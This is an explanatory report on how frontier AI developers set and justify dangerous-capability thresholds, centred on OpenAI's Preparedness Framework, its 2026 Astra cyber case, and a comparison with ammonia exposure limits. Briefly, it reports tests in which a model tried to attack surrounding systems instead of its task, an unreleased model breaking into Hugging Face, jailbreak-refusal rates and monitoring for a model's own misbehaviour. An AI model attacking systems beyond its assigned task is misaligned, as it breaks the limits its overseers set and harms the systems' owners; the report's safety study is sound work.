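# Publishing the reasons behind frontier AI capability thresholds

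## What is a capability threshold, and what does it mean to explain one?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer describes in advance, promising to add stronger protections, or to stop, if a model reaches it. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help a person with only basic scientific training create a known biological weapon. OpenAI has committed not to release a model that reaches this threshold until certain protections are in place.

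Thresholds like this apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a current example. Companies set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

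According to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind came third. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed other signatories still without one.

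The number of companies seems to have stayed at twelve. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article from early 2026, Williams and Freund count Anthropic and eleven others. The number of documents has grown faster. Anthropic's policy is on its ninth version, according to the index in METR's *Published company policies*, and in May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

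### From a threat to a threshold

A capability threshold usually starts from a threat model, which is an account of who could cause harm with a model, by what steps, and where the model would help. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the steps into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether its models can supply sensitive information at each one. Google DeepMind is unusually explicit about how it derives a threshold from a threat model. In the passage of its framework that METR reproduces, it identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to take one of those paths.

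Many thresholds also depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing something harmful, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose one novice in a hundred could carry out some dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and five in a hundred could do it with the model. The uplift would be four percentage points. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. If a company instead used the chatbots people already have as its baseline, it would find less uplift from the same model and cross its own threshold later.

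Developers can also set limits in terms of risk or computing power instead of abilities. A risk threshold limits the level of risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of aviation regulators, who set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum, an industry body that the large developers founded, would like AI developers to use risk thresholds eventually, but they lack the decades of failure data and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators have. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter. It settles on capability thresholds as a compromise, since a developer can test for an ability even when nobody can put a number on the risk. It concedes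 that abilities alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

Whatever its units, a threshold rests on a risk tolerance, which is the most harm, in severity and probability, that a developer says it will accept. An invented example is "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people." OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives no figure for how likely such harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leaders decide what counts as sufficient.

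### If a model reaches the level, a safeguard is due

A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, limit who gets access, or tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A threshold is more than a warning because it ties particular safeguards to a particular level of ability. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. High means that a model significantly expands existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens an unprecedented new route. Five of these six cases work roughly as follows.

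| Area and level | If a model can… | then OpenAI has to… |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | help a novice create a known threat, beyond what 2021 tools allow | tighten security, and have strong safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole engineering job itself when connected to laboratory tools | halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
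| Cybersecurity, High | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | tighten security, guard against misuse on outside release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and run novel attacks on such targets from a broad goal | halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
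| AI self-improvement, High | do for every OpenAI researcher what a very good mid-career engineering assistant would | tighten security |

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds, given what other developers' models already make possible. The distinction matters in practice because OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

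Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and no test directly measures whether it "could help a novice make a weapon". OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold. It calls these scores "indicative thresholds". Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it didn't, or ask for deeper study. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The committee makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

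### Three things a developer can explain

Suppose a bridge has a weight limit of 20 tonnes. Someone might ask the engineers why the limit is 20 and not 15 or 30, or how they know that a particular lorry weighs 22. If the engineers bolt on steel plates and let the lorry cross anyway, someone might also ask why they think the plates will hold. Even an excellent answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

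An AI developer can likewise explain why it set a threshold where it did, why it judges a given model to be above or below that threshold, and why its safeguards suffice for a model above it. The first explanation is the threshold rationale, which includes the evidence and assumptions behind the threshold, the people the developer consulted, and the alternatives it rejected. At OpenAI, the Capabilities Report covers the judgement about the model and the Safeguards Report covers the protections. OpenAI's framework provides for no comparable report on the threshold rationale, though the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

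The reasons for a test's cut-off score are different from the reasons for a capability threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model, illustrates the difference. One of the tests for Critical biological ability asks a model to predict how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. OpenAI set the test's indicative threshold at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. The company says that choosing this cut-off was difficult, and that internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts informed it. This gives a reason for the cut-off on one stand-in test, but it doesn't explain why Critical should begin at a new threat on the scale of the worst known pathogens rather than at something milder.

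### The Astra notice of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. Its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

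OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, though it did not claim that Astra had crossed it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic, which had withdrawn its own pause commitment that February.

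So the notice is a thin explanation of the judgement about a model, since OpenAI published no test results with it. On the threshold itself, OpenAI gave only the definition and a little history: it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near such abilities. The definition in the notice matches the one in the April 2025 framework almost word for word, so OpenAI evidently did not change the threshold to suit Astra.

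The notice gives no reason for the line. It doesn't explain why Critical requires flaws in "many" well-defended systems, when a flaw in one power grid might be bad enough. It also doesn't explain why the model must work without any human help, when a model that needed an hour of an expert's time could do nearly as much damage. Nor does it identify who settled on the wording or what alternatives they rejected. The framework goes a little further, warning that such a model could let a lone actor cause catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. This explains why a model above the line would be dangerous, but not why a slightly weaker model should fall under the milder rules for High.

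On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor there too, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led work, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These tests were simulations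 without the production safeguards, so they are better evidence of the models' tendencies than of how they would behave in the field.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra as its first model at the Critical level, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). None of these posts returned to the reasons for setting the threshold where it is. OpenAI had an occasion to do so, because in April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the notice, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as yet to come.

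### Why an outsider needs the reasons

Crossing a threshold slows a company's work and takes up computing power. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, partly because of a separate security incident, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These burdens give a company a motive to avoid crossing. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the burdensome consequences in the earlier version had given it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. The same incentive presumably also affects where a company sets the threshold in the first place, and its influence there is harder to see. The Astra case is some evidence that companies don't always act on this incentive, since OpenAI did declare a threshold reached and accept delays. But it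 can't show whether the threshold should have been lower to begin with.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks, found the commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, one commentator wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* of being "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber". The worry may have been justified, but OpenAI could have addressed it by showing what it thought a model just below Critical could do and why High safeguards would be enough for such a model.

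Two developers could publish identically worded cyber thresholds for different reasons. One might have spent months with security experts, who concluded that models below that level add little to what criminals can already do. The other might have looked at its release schedule and chosen a level it didn't expect to reach for two years. If neither gives its reasons, a regulator or customer comparing the two documents won't know that the thresholds were chosen differently.

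## What would a complete explanation of a threshold contain?

A reader would need to see every step between the harm a company fears and the level of ability at which it promises to act to tell those two developers apart. No standard specifies what such an explanation must contain. But researchers have worked out how an AI company could reason from a harm to a threshold, and regulators of chemicals, aircraft and nuclear plants have reasoned that way for decades. Their work suggests that a complete explanation has nine parts.

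| Part | What the developer would write down |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might cause the harm, by what steps, and which steps the model would make easier |
| Harm to be prevented | What counts as harm, how large it has to be, and over what period |
| Risk tolerance | How likely that harm may become before the developer refuses to accept it |
| Link from ability to harm | How much a given ability raises the odds of the harm |
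| Evidence | The studies, incidents and expert estimates behind each figure, including those that point the other way |
| Safety margin | How far the threshold sits below the estimated danger point, and why that far |
| Alternatives rejected | Other places the threshold could have gone, and what was wrong with them |
| People consulted, and their dissent | Who they were, what the developer asked them, and where they disagreed |
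| Conditions for revision | Which new findings would move the threshold, and in which direction |

Each part depends on the ones above it. A developer can't set a limit on ability until it has decided how much harm is too much, and it can't choose a sensible margin until it knows how reliable its evidence is. The rejected alternatives, the dissent and the conditions for revision are the easiest to leave out, because a developer can apply a threshold without them. They mostly help outsiders decide whether to trust the threshold.

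### From a risk tolerance to a test score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has proposed a way to derive a threshold from a risk tolerance. Under *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the developer should first commit to a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability of a given amount of damage per year. If the damage can't be quantified, the developer can describe the harm in words but must still give the probability as a number. One example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

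The developer then turns the tolerance into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues call measurable stand-ins for risk "key risk indicators", the most important of which are a model's scores on tests of dangerous ability. "Key control indicators" measure how well the safeguards work, for example how many times a month users trick the model into breaking its rules. The developer sets thresholds for the two in pairs. In an example the paper labels as fictional, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must hold its security at level 3 of a published scale to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the ability threshold and the safeguard threshold, the third follows.

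The hard part is knowing that 60% is the right score. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. The panel might identify the hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then make up the test, so a score would indicate a specific real-world risk, unlike an ordinary benchmark score. But they concede in a footnote that it is still difficult to link abilities to risks numerically with current methods, which is a large concession because the whole explanation depends on that link.

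They also ask developers to record their methods, the experts they used and the scenarios they considered. A developer may drop a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it should write down why. The record of scenarios and experts would go to "relevant stakeholders", which could mean the public or one government office.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had described a shorter version of the chain a few months earlier in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In their version, a company first decides how much risk is too much, then maps the routes from a model to the harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. However, they want risk estimates to inform the threshold without determining it,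 because the estimates are so unreliable. A company might find that its threshold allows more risk than it meant to accept and still keep the threshold, because the ability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Both could be fair reasons, but outsiders can judge them only if the company publishes them.

Koessler and colleagues also criticised companies for mostly asking whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and neglecting how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model, or society may improve its defences. So a full rationale could show that a threshold is needlessly low, as well as being useful to people who want lower ones.

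Companies asked for risk estimates have a motive to make them small. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among groups of assessors. One group could estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, another how much it helps them grow it, and so on through release. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total towards a convenient answer.

### Four choices in one sentence

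OpenAI's one-sentence threshold for biological and chemical weapons involves many decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches Tier 2, the middle of three tiers, if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done otherwise, and OpenAI assumes they would otherwise have "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The wording matches the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

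OpenAI's novices have basic technical training, so complete beginners don't count. To justify choosing this group, OpenAI would need rough estimates of how many novices and experts might try to cause harm, and how often each group fails because it lacks knowledge rather than a laboratory or materials. Many more people have some technical training than have a doctorate in microbiology, so a little help to each of them might add up to more danger. But experts need less help and presumably fail less often.

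There is some outside support for choosing novices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that help to low-skilled people was the only kind of uplift that all its members agreed on measuring. It also warned that information alone may not get such people past the practical obstacles. OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in Tier 1, its lowest. Microsoft had a separate Medium level for a model that gives a PhD-level expert some assistance with a known threat, according to the Forum's comparison of wordings. Readers can't tell from the wording which company, if either, has the better argument.

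The second choice is to use 2021 as the baseline year. The usual argument for a fixed year is that if a company compares each new model with the tools available at the time, every model may seem to add only a little risk while the total danger keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". It also gives two arguments against a fixed baseline. A company that keeps an old one may put itself at a disadvantage against less careful rivals, and real-world threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

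This explains why a company might choose a past year as its baseline, but not why that year should be 2021. Anthropic was using 2023 when the Forum made its comparison, and 2021 is the stricter baseline. OpenAI would need to say what a determined novice could do with the tools of 2021, and what the tools of 2023 added. It might also say how it enforces the comparison, since a volunteer in a trial today can't easily work with the internet as it was in 2021. Oddly, Tier 1 uses a different baseline, "publicly available information or search engines", with no year attached.

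To explain why its threshold covers "known" threats, OpenAI would have to specify which ones it had in mind. Some known agents would probably kill a handful of people, and others might start a pandemic. OpenAI says it prioritises biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe than the others it covers, yet it applies the same threshold to chemical threats. Koessler and colleagues expect this kind of inconsistency when a company sets capability thresholds without a common unit of risk, because two thresholds can look equally strict but allow very different amounts of harm. OpenAI's wording also covers only creating a threat, whereas Amazon's and Anthropic's extended to deploying one at the time of the Forum's comparison.

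The threshold depends mostly on what counts as "meaningful" uplift. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every developer qualifies uplift with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each has to judge for itself what the word covers. OpenAI's Tier 2 contains no quantity, although OpenAI describes its tiers as a system that "quantifies model capabilities". It does give examples of Tier 2 help, such as detailed information that resembles direct contact with a specialist and that a non-specialist would struggle to find online, but these show only the kind of help, not how much more often a novice would have to succeed.

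It is also unclear what level of harm the threshold is based on. The Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk as severe if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI explains that the two documents serve different purposes and may define catastrophe differently. But if the company had derived its threshold from the size of the harm, we would expect the threshold to differ between the documents, and the wording is the same. One possible explanation is that any known agent that could kill 50 people could also kill thousands, though that seems unlikely for chemical agents.

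OpenAI covers a few parts of a rationale in general terms. It says it draws on outside experts, allows for safety margins, and will publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework. But the margin applies to the judgement about a model, as in the Astra notice, and not to whether the threshold is in the right place.

### What a number for "meaningful" might look like

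Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a developer believes that ten groups a year try to make and release a certain biological agent, that 0.1% of attempts succeed without help from AI, and that a success kills 10,000 people on average. The expected toll without the model is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, because an attempt would be expected to succeed only once a century.

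Now suppose the developer will tolerate 50 added deaths a year. The total may then rise to 150, so the success rate may rise to 0.15%, which is 1.5 times the baseline. "Meaningful" assistance would be anything that lifts a novice's odds by more than half. As a formula:

highest acceptable success rate = baseline rate + tolerance ÷ (attempts × deaths per success)

If there are really twenty attempts a year, the baseline toll is 200 deaths and the total may rise to 250. The success rate can then rise only to 0.125%, 1.25 times the baseline. The table shows how the threshold changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

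| Change to the inputs | Deaths a year without the model | Highest acceptable success rate | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| 20 attempts a year, not 10 | 200 | 0.125% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 deaths per success, not 10,000 | 10 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.01% succeed without the model, not 0.1% | 10 | 0.06% | 6 |
| Tolerance of 10 added deaths, not 50 | 100 | 0.11% | 1.1 |

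Once the inputs are public, people who know different things can challenge different ones. An intelligence analyst might know that the number of attempts is closer to twenty. A microbiologist might think that 0.1% is far too high for amateurs. Lowering that baseline to 0.01% would raise the permitted multiple from 1.5 to 6, while the permitted increase would stay at 0.05 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk in absolute terms for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

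Someone else might object to the tolerance. Fifty added deaths a year, at 10,000 per attack, means one extra attack every 200 years on average. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other fields accept yearly odds of between one in a million and one in a hundred billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. By that standard, the invented tolerance is at least 5,000 times too lax, and it applies to an event ten times as deadly. The comparison is rough, since those limits cover things like tunnels and the transport of dangerous goods, and an AI model may bring larger benefits than a tunnel. But a developer that published the figure would have to argue that such differences justify it.

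A critic could also object that the formula assumes the model changes how often people succeed but not how many try. If the model encouraged five more groups a year to try, without improving their skills, the expected toll would reach 150 and use up the whole tolerance.

The same inputs determine how strong the safeguards have to be. Suppose an unprotected model would raise the success rate to 0.6%. The expected toll would be 600 deaths a year, 500 of them due to the model, so the safeguards would have to prevent 90% of the added deaths to bring them back down to 50. If the developer feared that its trials captured only half of the model's help, it could add a safety margin by lowering the threshold from 0.15% to 0.125%.

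The main objection to this exercise is that the numbers would be guesses, and that calculating with them would make them look like knowledge. Koessler and colleagues share this worry, warning that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants and give it a "veneer of plausibility". The concern is reasonable, but a threshold that depends on the word "meaningful" also rests on guesses, and people outside the company can't see them. OpenAI may already have figures of this sort, since it says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it doesn't give the estimates in the framework.

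### Ammonia, from mice to a published limit

Toxicologists have published reasoning of this kind for years. The Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) are concentrations of dangerous chemicals in air that American officials use to plan for emergencies such as a tanker crash. Each chemical has three levels. Above AEGL-1, people could feel notable discomfort. Above AEGL-2, they could suffer lasting harm or find it harder to escape. Above AEGL-3, they could die.

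Under the original procedure, which ran from 1996 to 2011, a small team searched the published literature, asked companies for unpublished data, and drafted a support document for each chemical. According to EPA's *Process for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs)*, a national advisory committee then had to approve the draft by consensus or a two-thirds vote. The government published the proposed levels in the Federal Register, its official journal, for 30 days of public comment, and the committee reviewed the comments and voted again. Finally, the National Academies, an independent scientific body, reviewed the result. If new data later cast doubt on a final level, the chemical went back to the committee.

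Ammonia is a useful example because it is so common in fertiliser, refrigeration and cleaning products. Its AEGL-3 for one hour is 1,100 parts per million (ppm). The support document, the National Research Council's *Ammonia Acute Exposure Guideline Levels* (2008), traces that number to two experiments on mice. In the first, from 1972, researchers exposed groups of ten mice for an hour. None died at 3,600 ppm, three at about 4,500 and nine at about 5,700. In the second, from 1982, another laboratory used groups of twelve. None died at about 3,400 ppm and all died at 4,860.

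The team fitted a curve to each set of deaths and read off the concentration that would kill 1% of the mice. The results were 3,374 and 3,317 ppm, which are close for experiments ten years apart. To get from mice to people, toxicologists divide by uncertainty factors, one for differences between species and one for differences between people. The team set the species factor at 1, because mice are unusually sensitive to irritating gases. It set the other at 3, because a reflex that closes the throat against ammonia is about three times less sensitive in the elderly than in the young. Dividing the two concentrations by 3 gives 1,125 and 1,106 ppm, which both round to 1,100.

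The team also checked the factor against human data. A larger factor would have lowered the half-hour limit to around 500 ppm, which volunteers in a 1949 study had breathed for half an hour without lasting harm. To get limits for other durations, the team used the rule that the square of the concentration multiplied by the exposure time stays constant. This gives 1,600 ppm for half an hour and 390 ppm for eight hours. The team acknowledges that the eight-hour figure is weaker because there were no data on rodent deaths from exposures longer than one hour.

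The document also gives the team's reasons for rejecting other evidence. After a tank failure killed 18 people at Potchefstroom in South Africa, consultants used a computer model of the gas cloud to estimate that nobody would die from five minutes at about 34,000 ppm. The mouse data, run through the same time rule, would put the five-minute limit near 3,800 ppm, so relying on the model could have made the limit roughly nine times higher. The team rejected the model because it couldn't estimate what people sheltering indoors had breathed and lacked weather readings from the day. The team also rejected a study in which a cat died after breathing 1,000 ppm, because the researchers had fed the gas through a tube that bypassed the nose, where the body absorbs most ammonia. It set aside the rat data because two laboratories had got lethal concentrations that differed by more than a factor of two.

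These details let a critic check and challenge the limits. Someone who thought that people vary by a factor of 10, not 3, could work out that the one-hour limit should be about 330 ppm. The document also lists other organisations' limits, including a one-hour limit of 750 ppm, which is lower than its own. Its references include a critical evaluation of the levels that R. A. Michaels published in a journal on industrial safety in 1998, while they were still proposals. Readers can also find misprints by redoing the calculations. In the appendix, the calculation for the one-hour AEGL-2 divides by 30 minutes where it should divide by 60, though the printed answer of 160 ppm is right.

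The process was also fairly open about who took part. The support document names its two drafters. The committee's minutes, collected in EPA's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) Committee Meetings and Minutes (1996-2010)*, contain the reasons for each level and the voting data. EPA's *Past Members of the Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGL) Committee (1996-2011)* lists the members by name and employer, and shows that the chairman worked for Honeywell, a large industrial company. Because the EPA disclosed this, a suspicious reader might suspect a conflict of interest. However, the National Research Council's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2007) names the outside scientists who reviewed the volume, but their comments are confidential.

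### Where the comparison with AI fails

The limit for ammonia is based on experiments in which researchers exposed mice to a measured concentration for an hour and counted the deaths. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with biological weapons, so AI companies test stand-in tasks, such as whether people with a model troubleshoot a laboratory procedure better than people without one. Toxicologists have a customary way to make their one large extrapolation, from mice to humans, but no agreed factor exists for extrapolating from a stand-in task to a finished weapon, or from a weapon to an attack.

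Data on attackers are also scarce. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little information from past incidents, and that it was split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to cause harm. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that AI risk estimates were mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often came from consulting experts. Better trials could improve the estimates of uplift, but they can't show how many groups will attempt an attack next year, which was the input that moved the invented threshold from 1.5 times the baseline to 1.25. The AEGL committee only needed to know what ammonia does to people who breathe it, and could leave others to estimate the odds of a tanker crash.

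Ammonia also doesn't change, so an experiment from 1972 was still good evidence in 2008. But a study of how much a chatbot helps a novice may be out of date within a year, because both the models and the other tools available to attackers will have changed. An AI company would therefore have to be much more specific than a toxicologist about what would make it revisit a threshold. It may also have to withhold part of its threat model for security reasons, which toxicologists rarely need to do with mouse data.

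The ammonia team had no reliable measurements of the concentration that kills a person, but it said so, explained why it trusted the mouse data more than the accident reconstructions, and showed its arithmetic. Thin evidence makes a rationale less certain, but people can still write one.

A more difficult difference arises when the evidence is too poor to support any number. The AEGL committee could decline to set a level and wait for better data, and the chemical would be no more dangerous than before. An AI company that declined to set a threshold would go on building more capable models with nothing to trigger stronger safeguards. It therefore has to set one, relying largely on the judgement of whichever experts it asked. Who those experts were, what they were asked and where they disagreed matter more for an AI threshold than for ammonia, where a doubtful reader can check the mouse studies.

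## What do developers say about how they chose their thresholds and whom they consulted?

Developers publish a fair amount about the harms they fear and how those harms could come about, but much less about why they set a threshold at one level of ability rather than a slightly lower one. When they mention outside advisers, they mostly describe them by type, such as "independent domain experts", and rarely name them.

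The frameworks change often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's current framework from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. METR collected the other companies' thresholds in December 2025, and some may have changed since.

### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI still used its April 2025 thresholds to classify Astra in September 2026, but it is rewriting them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it announced the rewrite after Astra possibly reached the Critical level and another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's reason is that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it builds. OpenAI does not seem to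 have published the new version by early December.

When OpenAI launched its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths, while the Frontier Governance Framework sets it at 50. Their bars for economic damage differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

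OpenAI explains the higher bar in a footnote. It says that its safety work also covers many lesser harms, and that it chose a high bar here so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a sensible reason for a high bar, but it would justify a bar of 500 deaths or 50,000 equally well.

The Frontier Governance Framework sets the lower bar because its figures follow the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as meant to advance the science and reflect the company's own evolving practice, so the higher figure is a better guide to what OpenAI itself regards as severe.

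OpenAI is more forthcoming about which dangers get a threshold at all. An area of ability has to pass five tests:

- Someone can describe a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm would reach the severe bar.
- People couldn't bring it about with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

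OpenAI also explains some of the gaps. It has no threshold for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant information is classified and an attacker would face physical barriers, such as getting fissile material. It has no tiers for political manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release deals with that risk better than testing before release. Outsiders can dispute these reasons if they think they are wrong.

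OpenAI then describes the risk behind each threshold. As with the cyber threshold that Astra reached, it mostly explains why a model above the line would be dangerous, but not why the line is where it is. For Critical biological ability, for instance, it warns of a new agent that could kill millions while society had few defences.

The High threshold for AI self-improvement, which involves a model as useful as a very good mid-career engineer, is an exception. OpenAI reasons that it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants a trigger early enough to get much of that work done. This doesn't explain why the trigger is a mid-career engineer and not a junior one. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and kept this up for several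 months. It doesn't say why it chose a fifth and not a third or a tenth.

### Whom OpenAI says it hears from

OpenAI says its choice of categories and thresholds draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. The 2026 document adds the European Commission. Readers can't tell from this list which experts looked at the biology threshold, what OpenAI asked them, or whether any of them thought the threshold should be lower.

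OpenAI also writes in a short section of its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" to help assess risks or judge whether safeguards suffice. The word "may" means OpenAI isn't committed to consulting anyone, and the purposes listed don't include choosing thresholds.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work on OpenAI's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also covers conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. According to OpenAI's summary, they will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The summary doesn't mention OpenAI consulting any of them about where to set its thresholds.

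### Anthropic and the science graduate

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. One of its four thresholds covers existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

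Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a table, beside its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The table has no column for reasons, but in the entry on novel weapons Anthropic says that scarce human expertise is currently the main barrier to developing them. It therefore puts the threshold at the point where a model could substitute for that expertise. In footnotes, Anthropic adds that there might be hundreds of such experts, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and that the weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Because Anthropic gives its reason, a virologist who thinks the main barrier is laboratory skill could challenge it.

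Anthropic makes no comparable claim about known weapons. It doesn't say what stops a science graduate from making one today, how much a model would have to reduce that obstacle, or why it chose graduates rather than people who left school at eighteen. None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all cover, and Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for leaving them out.

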